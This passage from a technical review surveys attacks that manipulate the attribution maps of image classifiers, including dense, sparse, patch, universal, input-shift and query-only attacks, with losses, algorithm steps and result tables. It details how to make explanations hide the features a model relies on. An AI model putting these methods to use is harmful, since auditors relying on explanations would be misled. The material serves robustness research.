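Softplus gives the attack a usable gradient before it reaches the kink. In the max example at (0.501, 0.500), feature 1's share of the ReLU gradient stays at exactly 1 for any small enough change. With softplus at sharpness β = 100, the share is 0.525 and falls when $x_1$ decreases or $x_2$ increases, which gives the attack a direction to follow. A smaller β makes this signal usable farther from the kink, but the softplus network then approximates the ReLU network less closely.

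Dombrowski and colleagues dealt with this by raising β from 10 to 100 during the search, which improved their results slightly. For the DenseNet-121 network, they raised it from 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU map. Both teams tested the finished images on the original ReLU network, so the substitution can't exaggerate an attack's strength, though it may make the attack weaker than it could be.

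### The attack compared with random noise

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 randomly chosen ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They targeted explanations from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They ran 300 rounds per image, with a step of 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. With a budget of 8, a pixel value can reach its limit in 16 rounds, so most of the search goes into refining which values to increase and which to decrease.

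The baseline was noise that randomly raised or lowered each value by ε. At ε = 8, noise alone reduced the average top-1000 overlap to under 30% for all three methods, while a complete shuffle would reduce it to about 2%. The top-k and mass-centre attacks had similar effects on the overlap and the rank correlation, and both were far more effective than noise. The attacks changed none of the labels and did not significantly change the network's confidence.

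Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, repeated the experiment on SqueezeNet with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. They concluded that the noise result says more about top-k overlap than about the maps. If a bright line one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, the overlap can drop to zero although nobody looking at the map would notice. Their alternative counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within $w$ pixels of it, horizontally and vertically. With $S$ for the original top $k$, $T$ for the new top $k$ and $N_w$ for the surrounding windows of $(2w+1) \times (2w+1)$ pixels, the two scores are

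$$\frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

For integrated gradients on SqueezeNet, they report these averages:

| Change to the input | Top-1000 overlap | Preserved within 3 pixels (both scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 and 0.85 |
| Mass-centre attack | 0.09 | 0.21 and 0.40 |
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 and 0.32 |

They don't state the budget for these averages, but it was probably 8, since the result for noise nearly matches the earlier one at that budget.

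The objection holds for noise, since most of the pixels that noise removes from the top 1,000 have a replacement within 3 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues had also noticed that noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. But even with the tolerance, about 70% of the top pixels have no counterpart nearby after the top-k attack. Kamath and colleagues' own ImageNet results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that fragile attributions are "an effect of using fragile robustness metrics".

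Noise was also much less harmful on a set of 128 × 128 pixel flower photographs. With a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet classifier, it left 82% of the top 1,000 pixels of integrated gradients in place, while the mass-centre attack left 42% and the top-k attack 18%. This is clearer evidence of deliberate manipulation than the original experiment, because random noise with the same budget did little harm.

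#### How much tolerance is too much?

The tolerant scores look more reassuring on small images partly because more pixels match by chance. On Fashion-MNIST (28 × 28 images of clothing), the top-k attack with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced the top-100 overlap of integrated gradients to 38%, while over 90% of the top pixels had a counterpart within one pixel. However, the windows around 100 pixels contain up to 900 positions in total and the image has only 784, so two sets of 100 pixels picked at random would score about 70%.

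Kamath and colleagues also propose selecting the top pixels so that they spread over the image. A greedy procedure repeatedly picks the highest-scored remaining pixel and rules out its neighbours. With this rule and a 3-pixel tolerance, the score after the top-k attack on ImageNet rises to about 0.74. This is little evidence that the map survived, because by a rough calculation two unrelated sets of pixels chosen with the same spacing would score about three quarters. The 7 × 7 windows around 1,000 spread-out pixels could cover up to 49,000 of the image's 51,529 pixels. For the flower images, the windows contain more pixels in total, counting overlaps, than the image does.

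They also surveyed people, showing them a picture of a flower with its original map and the map after an attack or noise. In two questions about the top-k attack, 70% and 81% of answers supported the tolerant measure over plain overlap, as did 94% in a question about noise. These percentages are consistent with about 30 answers per question. The scoring also favours the tolerant measure, because it counts "both explain the image well, but are dissimilar" as a vote for it, even though people who chose that answer had noticed the change that overlap records. The survey still suggests that a map with low overlap doesn't necessarily look wrong.

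Kamath and colleagues aimed an attack at the tolerant measure, using a tolerance of one pixel, and it was weaker than the original attack by both measures. This may be because moving scores further is harder, or just because the modified objective is harder to optimise. However, the mass-centre attack, which has to move scores further, shows that budgets of this size allow large displacements on ImageNet.

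### Which methods and images are hardest to attack?

Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of their three methods to attack, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, by overlap, rank correlation and centre shift. There is a plausible reason. Integrated gradients averages the slopes at many points between the baseline and the input, 100 in this experiment. At a fraction $t$ of the way, a perturbation $\delta$ of the input shifts the point by only $t\delta$, so the average shift is half the size of the perturbation. The attacker also has to change the slopes at many points at once. (This doesn't protect every input: in the max example, integrated gradients flipped completely.)

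Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, found a similar result using a different search on 100 MNIST digits. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT resisted manipulation best, while gradient × input and guided backpropagation resisted it least. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that keeps only positive signals as they pass back through the network.

The ranking does not carry over to random noise. Kamath and colleagues added noise to about 500 ImageNet pictures and compared six methods on ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers:

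| Explanation method | Top-1000 overlap after noise | Preserved within 3 pixels (lower score) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| GradSHAP (a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values) | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Here the plain gradient does best and integrated gradients comes fourth. LRP is the only method for which noise moves most top pixels more than 3 pixels away. On MNIST, however, LRP and gradient × input had the same overlap, 0.69, as expected for networks where the two methods produce the same map. A method's rank can therefore change with the network.

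*Rethinking Robustness*, the 2025 paper that warned against penalising justified changes in a map, also puts integrated gradients among the less robust methods, but it measures robustness differently. It averages the ℓ2 distance between the original map and the maps of similar images without scaling the maps first, so a method with larger attribution values can look less stable. The paper also tests how well each map predicts the drop in the network's output when groups of features are removed. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but did worst on this test, while integrated gradients and gradient × input did better. The most stable map may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants to know what the network relies on.

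Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 pictures harder to attack than ImageNet pictures, which fits their argument that an ℓ∞ budget gives the attacker more room when there are more pixels. But the comparison changes more than image size. They trained the CIFAR-10 network themselves, and they counted the top 100 of 1,024 pixels instead of the top 1,000 of about 50,000, so a random shuffle would leave an overlap of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. Testing the effect of image size alone would require the same pictures at several resolutions, with similar networks and the same share of top pixels.

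### Reproducing a chosen map

Scrambling a map is easier than replacing it with a particular one. Dombrowski and colleagues attempted replacement on VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier. For each run, they picked two random images, computed the map of one, and altered the other until its map looked the same. They did this for 100 images with each of six methods: the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before passing the signal back. In their best-known example, the map of a manipulated image spells out "this explanation was manipulated".

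Their two-term loss function weights the map error by $10^{11}$ and the output term by $10^6$. The weight on the map error is so large because each map's scores sum to 1, which makes the squared errors between maps tiny. The search ran for 1,500 steps with most attribution methods and 500 with integrated gradients.

For each of the six methods, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered pictures closely resembled the originals, as measured by SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. The predicted label never changed. The median output change was around 0.001, so the probability of the winning class typically moved by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Results for the gradient were similar on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. The attack also worked against LRP on CIFAR-10.

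Since this attack has no budget, the size of the perturbation is an outcome. The search starts at the original picture and takes a limited number of small steps, which tends to keep the perturbation small, but nothing in the loss function rewards a smaller one. (The supplement describes the second weight as applying to the images, but the published formula contains no term for the change to the image.)

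It is hard to say how much more the input must change to produce a chosen map than to scramble one, because the two attacks were measured differently. Ghorbani and colleagues fix the largest change to any value and measure how far the map moves, while Dombrowski and colleagues fix the target map and measure the mean squared error of the changed picture. If no value changes by more than 8/255, that error cannot exceed $(8/255)^2 \approx 0.001$, so a picture with a larger error must have broken the 8/255 limit. A picture with a smaller error may have broken it too, because a few pixels could have changed a great deal.

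Even if the two studies used the same units, they would still differ in their networks and in what they required of the prediction. Both successfully attacked the plain gradient and integrated gradients on ImageNet with changes that are hard to see. When the target map differs enough from the original, the change sizes measured on VGG-16 are also upper limits on the change needed to scramble the map on that network.

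### The price of keeping the prediction

An attacker has to balance the size of the perturbation, the change in the map and the change in the prediction. One can write the smallest sufficient perturbation as a function of the other two:

$$\varepsilon^*(\Delta, \tau) = \min\big\{\|\delta\| \;:\; D(h(x), h(x+\delta)) \ge \Delta,\;\; \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \le \tau \big\}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the required change in the map and $\tau$ is the tolerated change in the output. A larger $\Delta$ or a smaller $\tau$ can only raise $\varepsilon^*$. Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, while Dombrowski and colleagues keep $\tau$ very small in practice.

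Neither study varied $\tau$ while holding the rest fixed, so how much it adds to the required input change is unknown. It appears to add little. The first attack barely changed the network's confidence even though it was not constrained to preserve it, and the second reproduced entire maps with almost no change in the probabilities. We would expect this if holding the score constant rules out only one of the thousands of directions in which the input can change.

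For some inputs, even keeping the label unchanged is difficult. In *Rethinking Robustness*, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value changed the label of about half the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 aeroplane, and noise of up to 0.06 changed the label of 85%. With normally distributed noise at a standard deviation of 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept their label. An attacker can search for a copy that keeps its label, but a noise baseline at such a budget describes only the few copies that do, and these may be unusual.

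The paper argues that two inputs should count as similar only if the network gives them similar scores for the predicted class. A separate image generator for each picture, trained on about 1,500 copies of it, therefore produces variants whose class score stays within a set distance of the original's. With this test, the explanation methods ranked in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks, whereas their order changed under an older sensitivity measure. This supports the claim that the test separates an explanation method's weaknesses from the network's.

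The limit on the class score is loose, though, because the experiments allow a difference of 5 before the softmax. If the other class scores stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, which would lower a probability of 99.9% to 87%. The perturbations from VGG-16 preserve the prediction far more closely. The test also averages over the generated pictures, so it measures what happens to the map of a typical variant, not the smallest change that an attacker could use.

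### Searching for the worst case

The quantity that matters for an attacker with a fixed budget is the maximum. Sarpong and Commey give the standard definition, called max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \sup_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|h(y) - h(x)\|$$

The worst-case attribution deviation is the largest change in the map anywhere within a distance $r$ of the input. Any attack or sample gives a lower bound on this maximum. Wang and Kong (2023) derive an upper bound in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations*.

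Huang and colleagues tested how much of the damage random sampling misses. Their search is a genetic algorithm. It starts from 1,000 perturbed copies of an image, favours the copies whose maps have changed most, combines and mutates them, and repeats this 500 times. Copies that change the label get a negative score, so the search abandons them. The random baseline had the same number of tries, half a million per image. The radii reflect how far apart images of different classes lie in each data set, and they look like ℓ∞ sizes on a scale from 0 to 1: the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.03 is then nearly 8/255. Averages over 100 images were as follows:

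| Data set and radius | Largest map change found by search (mean squared error) | Largest found by random sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.549 | 0.271 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 42.436 | 0.589 | 72 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces), 0.05 | 3.204 | 0.013 | 246 |

The errors can't be compared across rows because the maps differ in scale, but the ratios can. On the face images, the error found with half a million random perturbations was less than 1% of the error found by a search with the same number of tries.

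They also estimated how often random noise makes a map inconsistent with the original, which they define as a Pearson correlation below 0.4 with the label unchanged. Plain sampling can't measure very small probabilities, so they split the event into stages. If a tenth of the samples pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for five stages, the probability is $10^{-5}$. For normally trained networks, the typical probability was about 2% on MNIST, one in a hundred million on CIFAR-10 and less than one in a billion on CelebA. The genetic search nevertheless found perturbations within the same radii that brought the average correlation down to 0.06, 0.02 and 0.08. (These probabilities vary enormously. In a separate test with ten CIFAR-10 images, the typical figure was 45%.)

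This result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that noise displaces about 70% of the top pixels on ImageNet, because the two tests differ in several ways that would make the effect look smaller here. Noise that changes every value by exactly ε has an ℓ2 size about 1.7 times that of the noise Huang and colleagues used, which was spread evenly between −ε and ε. A correlation over the whole map also reacts much less than top-k overlap when neighbouring pixels swap scores. Different networks and explanation methods may also account for some of the gap.

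Some robustness tests still use very few random samples. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, draws ten random perturbations of up to 0.02 per value and takes the largest ratio of map change to perturbation size. The paper notes that this is not an exact worst-case bound. Ten samples can compare methods under ordinary noise, but given how much half a million samples missed, a low score is almost no evidence that an attacker would need a large perturbation.

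## Can the change be confined to a few pixels, a patch or a fixed pattern?

The dense attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues change nearly every value in an image by a few steps. A structured attack instead limits how many values change, where they lie or what pattern they form, and usually allows a much larger change to each. Such an attack can push almost all of the highest-scored pixels out of the top ranks by altering about 1% of the image's pixels, without changing the label.

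Limiting how many values an attacker can change makes the required change larger in other norms. In the max example at (0.501, 0.500), the gradient flips as soon as $x_1$ drops below $x_2$. An attacker who can change both values has to move each by just over 0.0005, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 0.0007. An attacker who can change only $x_1$ has to lower it by just over 0.001, which doubles the ℓ∞ size and increases the ℓ2 size by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

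The penalty can be much larger in a real image. Suppose the attacker has to change a neuron's input by $c$ to switch the neuron, and can change only the image values in a set $M$. The smallest ℓ∞ size is then $c / \sum_{i \in M} |w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the neuron's weight on value $i$. If all the weights are equally large, confining the change to 1% of the values makes each change 100 times as large and the ℓ2 size 10 times as large. A dense change of 8 steps would become a sparse change of 800 steps, but the scale has only 255. By this rough calculation, a sparse attack works only if some pixels have far more influence than others, or if a dense attack would need much less than 8 steps.

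### A few pixels

Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models*, look for a prediction-preserving attack that changes as few features as possible. Ajalloeian's thesis, *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023), describes the method and results in full. The attack is white-box and lowers the loss

$$L(\tilde x) = \sum_{i \in B} |h_i(\tilde x)| + \gamma\,\|g(\tilde x) - g(x)\|^2$$

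The first term lowers the scores of the original top $k$ features, $B$, and the second keeps the output steady, as in the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues. The algorithm, called GrID, first adds pixels to the perturbation:

1. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to the current image.
2. Among the pixels not yet selected, select the $n$ with the largest gradient. ($n$ is 1 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet, where adding one pixel at a time would be too slow.)
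3. Move all the selected pixels one step in the direction that lowers $L$, and clip them to the valid range.
4. Repeat until none of the original top $k$ features is still in the top $k$, or until the number of selected pixels reaches the budget.

The algorithm then undoes unnecessary pixel changes. Starting with the smallest change, it restores the changed pixels to their original values one at a time. If the top-k overlap hasn't risen and the label is still correct, the pixel stays restored. Otherwise the algorithm puts the change back.

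Earlier sparse attacks on predictions pushed each selected value to the end of its range in one step. Ajalloeian found that this often changed the predicted label, so GrID uses smaller steps.

#### Comparison with simpler sparse attacks

The simplest alternative changes only the $k$ highest-scored pixels, in a single step. The output term of $L$ and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so this step doesn't account for the prediction. On ImageNet, it changed the label of about a fifth of the images and still left 16–23% of the top pixels in the top $k$.

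A stronger alternative is projected gradient descent (PGD) with an ℓ0 limit. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same kind of search with an ℓ∞ budget. After each step, the ℓ0 version replaces the result with the nearest valid image that differs from the original in at most $k$ pixels, using a projection from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

Ajalloeian tested the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 network and on 500 ImageNet images with VGG-16. The attacks could change up to 20 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 in each ImageNet image.

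| Data set and explanation | Attack | Pixels changed | Top-k overlap | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient | ℓ0 PGD | 20 | 0.060 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | GrID | 12.2 | 0.017 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | ℓ0 PGD | 20 | 0.049 | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | GrID | 14.7 | 0.019 | 100% |
| ImageNet, gradient | ℓ0 PGD | 1,000 | 0.029 | 99.1% |
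| ImageNet, gradient | GrID | 506 | 0.023 | 97.4% |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | ℓ0 PGD | 1,000 | 0.048 | 100% |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | GrID | 423 | 0.060 | 95.1% |

Gradient × input and DeepLIFT gave similar results, with about 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 500 on ImageNet. An overlap of 0.02 is about what randomly shuffling all the pixel scores would produce.

The pixel counts overstate GrID's advantage, because ℓ0 PGD always changes as many pixels as it is allowed; its objective doesn't reward changing fewer. Ajalloeian corrected for this on CIFAR-10 by applying GrID's pruning stage to the PGD result. This reduced PGD's count from 20 pixels to 15.7, with an overlap of 0.053, so the fairer comparison there is about 12 pixels for GrID and 16 for PGD. On ImageNet, PGD preserved more labels for all four explanation methods and reached a lower overlap for three of them. The paper's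 general claim that GrID alters explanations more than PGD therefore doesn't hold for those three.

#### Hiding k features by changing fewer than k

Ajalloeian and colleagues also conclude that an attacker can conceal the $k$ most important features by changing fewer than $k$ features. On CIFAR-10 images, for example, changing 12 pixels removed all but about 0.3 of the top 20 on average. Changing one influential pixel can alter the scores of many others because the gradient at each pixel depends on which neurons are active, and those neurons also respond to other pixels.

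The claim depends on how one counts, though, since changing 12 pixels in a colour image may involve changing up to 36 values. "Conceal" also only means that the features leave the top $k$. They may still have substantial scores, or a neighbouring pixel may have taken their place, as Kamath and colleagues pointed out about top-k overlap in general. In one example, however, changing 0.3% of the pixels moved the map's focus from a trailer truck to the background, which is much more than a one-pixel shift.

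Tabular data give weaker support. Ajalloeian attacked two kinds of network on two data sets, again with $k$ = 20. On Epsilon, which has 2,000 features, GrID changed about 19 features and left an overlap of 0.11, so about two of the original top 20 features stayed in the top 20. On Yahoo, which has 519 features, it changed 12 to 16 and left an overlap of 0.09 to 0.26. GrID beat ℓ0 PGD in every case, but it didn't completely hide the top features on average. The tabular results also don't include how often the prediction stayed the same. The effect may be weaker because a table has no neighbouring, nearly interchangeable features for the scores to move to.

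Hiding one feature may be easier. Ajalloeian trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using a subset of the data that strengthened its reliance on gender. For one woman predicted to have a low income, integrated gradients originally gave "female" the largest negative score. The attack changed a few other features, left gender alone, and reduced that score to almost nothing without changing the prediction. The ranking of the other features stayed similar, which makes the manipulated explanation more believable. This is a single example, so we can't tell from it how often the attack would succeed.

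### A patch that Grad-CAM does not highlight

An attack can also confine the perturbation to a fixed area but allow any pixel values inside it. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) used a 64 × 64 patch in the corner of a 224 × 224 image, which covers 8.2% of the picture. Their attack changes the label, so it isn't prediction-preserving. It is designed to keep the map for the new label from revealing the patch.

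An ordinary adversarial patch makes the network predict a chosen class $t$, but Grad-CAM then highlights the patch. Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty for this:

$$\min_z\; \ell(\tilde x, t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in M} h^t_i(\tilde x)$$

Here $z$ holds the patch's pixel values, $\tilde x$ is the image with the patch on it, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss for class $t$, $M$ is the patch area, and $h^t$ is the Grad-CAM map for class $t$, scaled to sum to 1. The second term is the share of the map's total score that lies on the patch. For a uniform map, this share would be 8.2%.

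| Network | Patch | Images given the chosen label | Share of score on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG-19 | With penalty | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | With penalty | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | With penalty | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The VGG-19 figures cover 50,000 ImageNet images, and those for the other two networks cover 5,000 each. When the attack also had to keep the patch out of the map, it failed on a fifth of the images for VGG-19 and on a far smaller share for the other two. When any wrong label would do, the VGG-19 attack almost always worked, and 2.6% of the score lay on the patch.

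This design avoids an ambiguity in prediction-preserving attacks, where the network may rely on different features after the perturbation. Only the patch has changed, so it must have caused the new label, and a map that leaves it out is misleading about the cause. The Grad-CAM map may still be accurate for the layer it is computed from. Each cell in the last convolutional layer draws on a large part of the image, so a patch can raise activations in cells well outside its borders. The error would then be treating a position in that layer as the same position in the image.

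The attack partly carried over to another explanation method, which slides a small black box across the image and records how much the class score falls. With the penalty, the patch's share of that map fell from 80% to 32%. That is still almost four times the share of the image that the patch covers, so a careful viewer could probably find it. This test used a VGG-19 model that its developers had trained to produce better Grad-CAM maps. On the same model, only 3.2% of the Grad-CAM score fell on the patch.

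A single patch can also work on many images. Subramanya and colleagues trained one for each of 20 object classes and tested them on new pictures. Each patch received at most 3.7% of the Grad-CAM score. The patches produced the chosen label on at least 84% of the pictures for 19 classes, but on only 34% for "cow". Ordinary patches for "bus" and "potted plant" received about 1% of the score or less even without a penalty.

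### One pattern for many images

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. It may cover the whole image faintly, so it can be dense in every norm. What it restricts is the attacker's ability to adapt the change to each input. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, look for the pattern that most changes the attribution maps of a set of $n$ training images:

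$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|h(x_i + \delta) - h(x_i)\|_2^2$$

One method uses gradient ascent to increase this average directly, adding a little random noise because the average's gradient is zero when $\delta$ is zero. The other computes the direction in which the map changes fastest for each training image, then finds the single direction that best matches all of them.

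The budget was 1000/256, or about 3.9, for Tiny-ImageNet and 100/256, or about 0.39, for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the images have their original sizes, spreading these budgets evenly would change each value by about 9 steps on Tiny-ImageNet and 2 on CIFAR-10. The damage measure is the length of the difference between the two maps divided by the length of the original map. For VGG-16, the direct method gave these averages on test images:

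| Data set and explanation | Random noise | Universal pattern | Separate perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, gradient | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Perturbations made separately for each image did more damage than noise. Across these cases and the equivalent ones for MobileNet, a smaller network, the universal pattern achieved between a quarter and just over two thirds of that extra damage. The universal attack is weaker, but the attacker doesn't need to see the image in advance.

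On two small MNIST networks, a universal pattern did more damage than perturbations tailored to each image (1.50 against 1.02 for one network). A tailored attack could always use the universal pattern, so the search for tailored perturbations must have missed much better ones.

The optimisation problem doesn't require the label to stay the same, and the comparison doesn't show how often it did. Universal patterns designed to change labels also damaged the maps almost as much as patterns designed to damage them. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from images whose label changed, so these results don't establish how large a universal perturbation must be to damage the maps while preserving the predictions.

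Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, instead train a generator to produce universal patterns that change the label but keep the original map. They report high success rates with small changes to the maps on three data sets.

### A constant shift with a matching change to the model

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same vector $m$ to every input and alter the network to cancel it out. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gets the new bias $b - w \cdot m$, so that

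$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

Every later layer receives the same values as before, so the predictions and gradients are identical. But gradient × input now multiplies each component of the gradient by $x_i + m_i$ instead of $x_i$.

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ outputs 2.5 at (0.5, 0.5), and gradient × input gives the attribution (1, 1.5). If we lower $x_2$ by 0.5 and add 1.5 to the bias, the output is still 2.5 but the attribution becomes (1, 0). The second feature's score drops to zero, although the feature affects the output just as it did before.

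Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel range of an MNIST network's inputs from 0–1 to −1–0. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same, while gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline changed. For integrated gradients, shifting the inputs by $m$ is equivalent to using the baseline $-m$ in the original network, so this is another case of the baseline changing the explanation. Integrated gradients with a black baseline was unaffected, because the pixel value for black shifted with the images, but a checkerboard-shaped shift changed its maps too.

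An attacker can also choose the picture that appears in the map. To make gradient × input produce a target map $h^t$ at an input $x$, the shift has to be

$$m_i = \frac{h^t_i}{\partial f / \partial x_i} - x_i$$

Kindermans and colleagues made a cat visible in the explanation of a handwritten digit, using a drawing of a cat as the target. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel because otherwise only the cat would have been visible. This limit is about 77 steps on the 0–255 scale, nearly ten times the usual dense budget of 8. On a 28 × 28 image, it allows an ℓ2 size of up to 8.4.

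These sizes are not comparable with those of input-only attacks, because the attacker also has to change the model. For gradient × input, the shift changes each score by exactly $m_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so a small shift has a small effect and doesn't exploit any kinks or curvature. The same mismatch could arise by accident if someone changed how the data are encoded. Normalising the inputs to undo the shift restores many of the maps, but Kindermans and colleagues caution that this won't work for every transformation.

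### Sparse and dense changes to the same input

Group-sparse attacks confine the perturbation to a few blocks of neighbouring pixels. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that its version, StrAttack, needs no larger a perturbation than leading dense attacks, whether measured by ℓ1 size (the sum of the absolute changes), ℓ2 size or ℓ∞ size. But StrAttack was built to change predictions, as were *GSE* and ATOS, which Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) introduce in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to use these attacks against attribution maps.

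For attribution maps, the closest match between a sparse and a dense attack is on integrated gradients and ImageNet. The dense top-k attack reduced the top-1000 overlap to 0.05 on SqueezeNet, probably with a budget of 8/255, and GrID reduced it to 0.06 on VGG-16 by changing 423 pixels. Ajalloeian counts pixels but doesn't measure how far they moved, so only upper limits are available for the other norms. For the same 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, they are:

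| Perturbation | ℓ0 (values) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attack, 8/255 | up to 150,528 | 0.031 | up to 12.2 |
| GrID, 423 pixels | up to 1,268 | up to 1 | up to 35.6 |
| ℓ0 PGD, 1,000 pixels | up to 3,000 | up to 1 | up to 54.8 |
| 64 × 64 patch (changes the label) | up to 12,288 | up to 1 | up to 110.9 |

GrID's change is over a hundred times smaller than the dense attack's in ℓ0 but may be up to 32 times larger in ℓ∞. Either could be larger in ℓ2. If GrID changes all three values of each pixel it alters, the two attacks are equal in ℓ2 when the root-mean-square change to those values is about 87 of the 255 steps. Below that, GrID's change is smaller in ℓ2 as well.

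Changes of that size can be easy to see, and Ajalloeian acknowledges that some of GrID's altered pixels are visible. For attacks on predictions, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* deals with this by limiting both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change. Ajalloeian suggests adding an ℓ∞ limit to GrID and expects that it would then have to change more pixels, but doesn't measure how many.

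## How much change does an attacker need without access to gradients?

A black-box attacker must find a perturbation by trial and error, using only the class probabilities and, in most of the attacks below, the attribution map that the system returns for each image. Each trial is a query, and queries can cost money, hit a usage limit or attract attention. An attacker with too few queries also tends to move the image in partly wrong directions, which makes the final perturbation larger than necessary.

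How much larger depends on the number of input values. Suppose the attacker tries $n$ small random changes to an image with $d$ values, records how much each one raises or lowers the loss, and averages the changes, weighted by their results. The cosine of the angle between this average and the true gradient of the loss is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With 50,000 queries, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 0.5, so the attacker has to move about twice as far (in ℓ2) as someone who knows the gradient. With 10,000 queries, it is four times as far. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, 50,000 queries give a cosine of 0.97, and the extra distance almost disappears. These figures assume that the gradient's direction stays the same along the way, which is optimistic for a real network.

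The explanation also gives away some of what the attacker lacks. A gradient map is already the gradient of the class score, so the missing piece is how the map changes with the input, which the Hessian $H$ describes. To bring a signed gradient map closer to a target $h^t$, the attacker should move against $H(h(x) - h^t)$, and a single extra query estimates this:

$$H\big(h(x) - h^t\big) \approx \frac{h\big(x + t\,(h(x) - h^t)\big) - h(x)}{t}$$

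Here $t$ is a small step size. The shortcut fails if the system drops the signs or merges the three colour channels into one score per pixel, as many do. None of the attacks below uses this shortcut.

### Evolving an image towards a chosen map

Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reproduce a chosen map using only the network's outputs and explanations. Their attack, AttaXAI, minimises almost the same loss $L$ as the white-box attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which combines the map's squared distance from the target with the squared change in the network's output. For ImageNet they also copied the weights of the two terms. The search is an evolution strategy, a method that improves a whole distribution of candidates instead of a single one:

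1. Draw a set of λ candidate images $z_k$ from a normal distribution centred on the current image $\tilde x$, with standard deviation σ.
2. Query the system with each candidate and compute its loss from the returned probabilities and map.
3. Estimate the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_k L(z_k)\,(z_k - \tilde x)/\sigma^2$.
4. Move the centre the other way, adjust σ by a similar rule, and reduce the learning rate by 0.1%.
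5. Repeat until the attack has used 50,000 queries.

This search doesn't need softplus. In the max example at (0.501, 0.500), about 47% of the candidates land on the other side of the kink if σ is 0.01. If the target is (0, 1), those candidates have a lower loss, so the search moves its centre towards them.

Tamam and colleagues attacked 100 random pairs of images for each combination of network and explanation method. The methods were the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. The label survived in every case. Averaged over the runs, the errors after 10,000 and 50,000 queries were:

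| Network and data set | Input error | Map error | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.010 → 0.034 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ → 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ → 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
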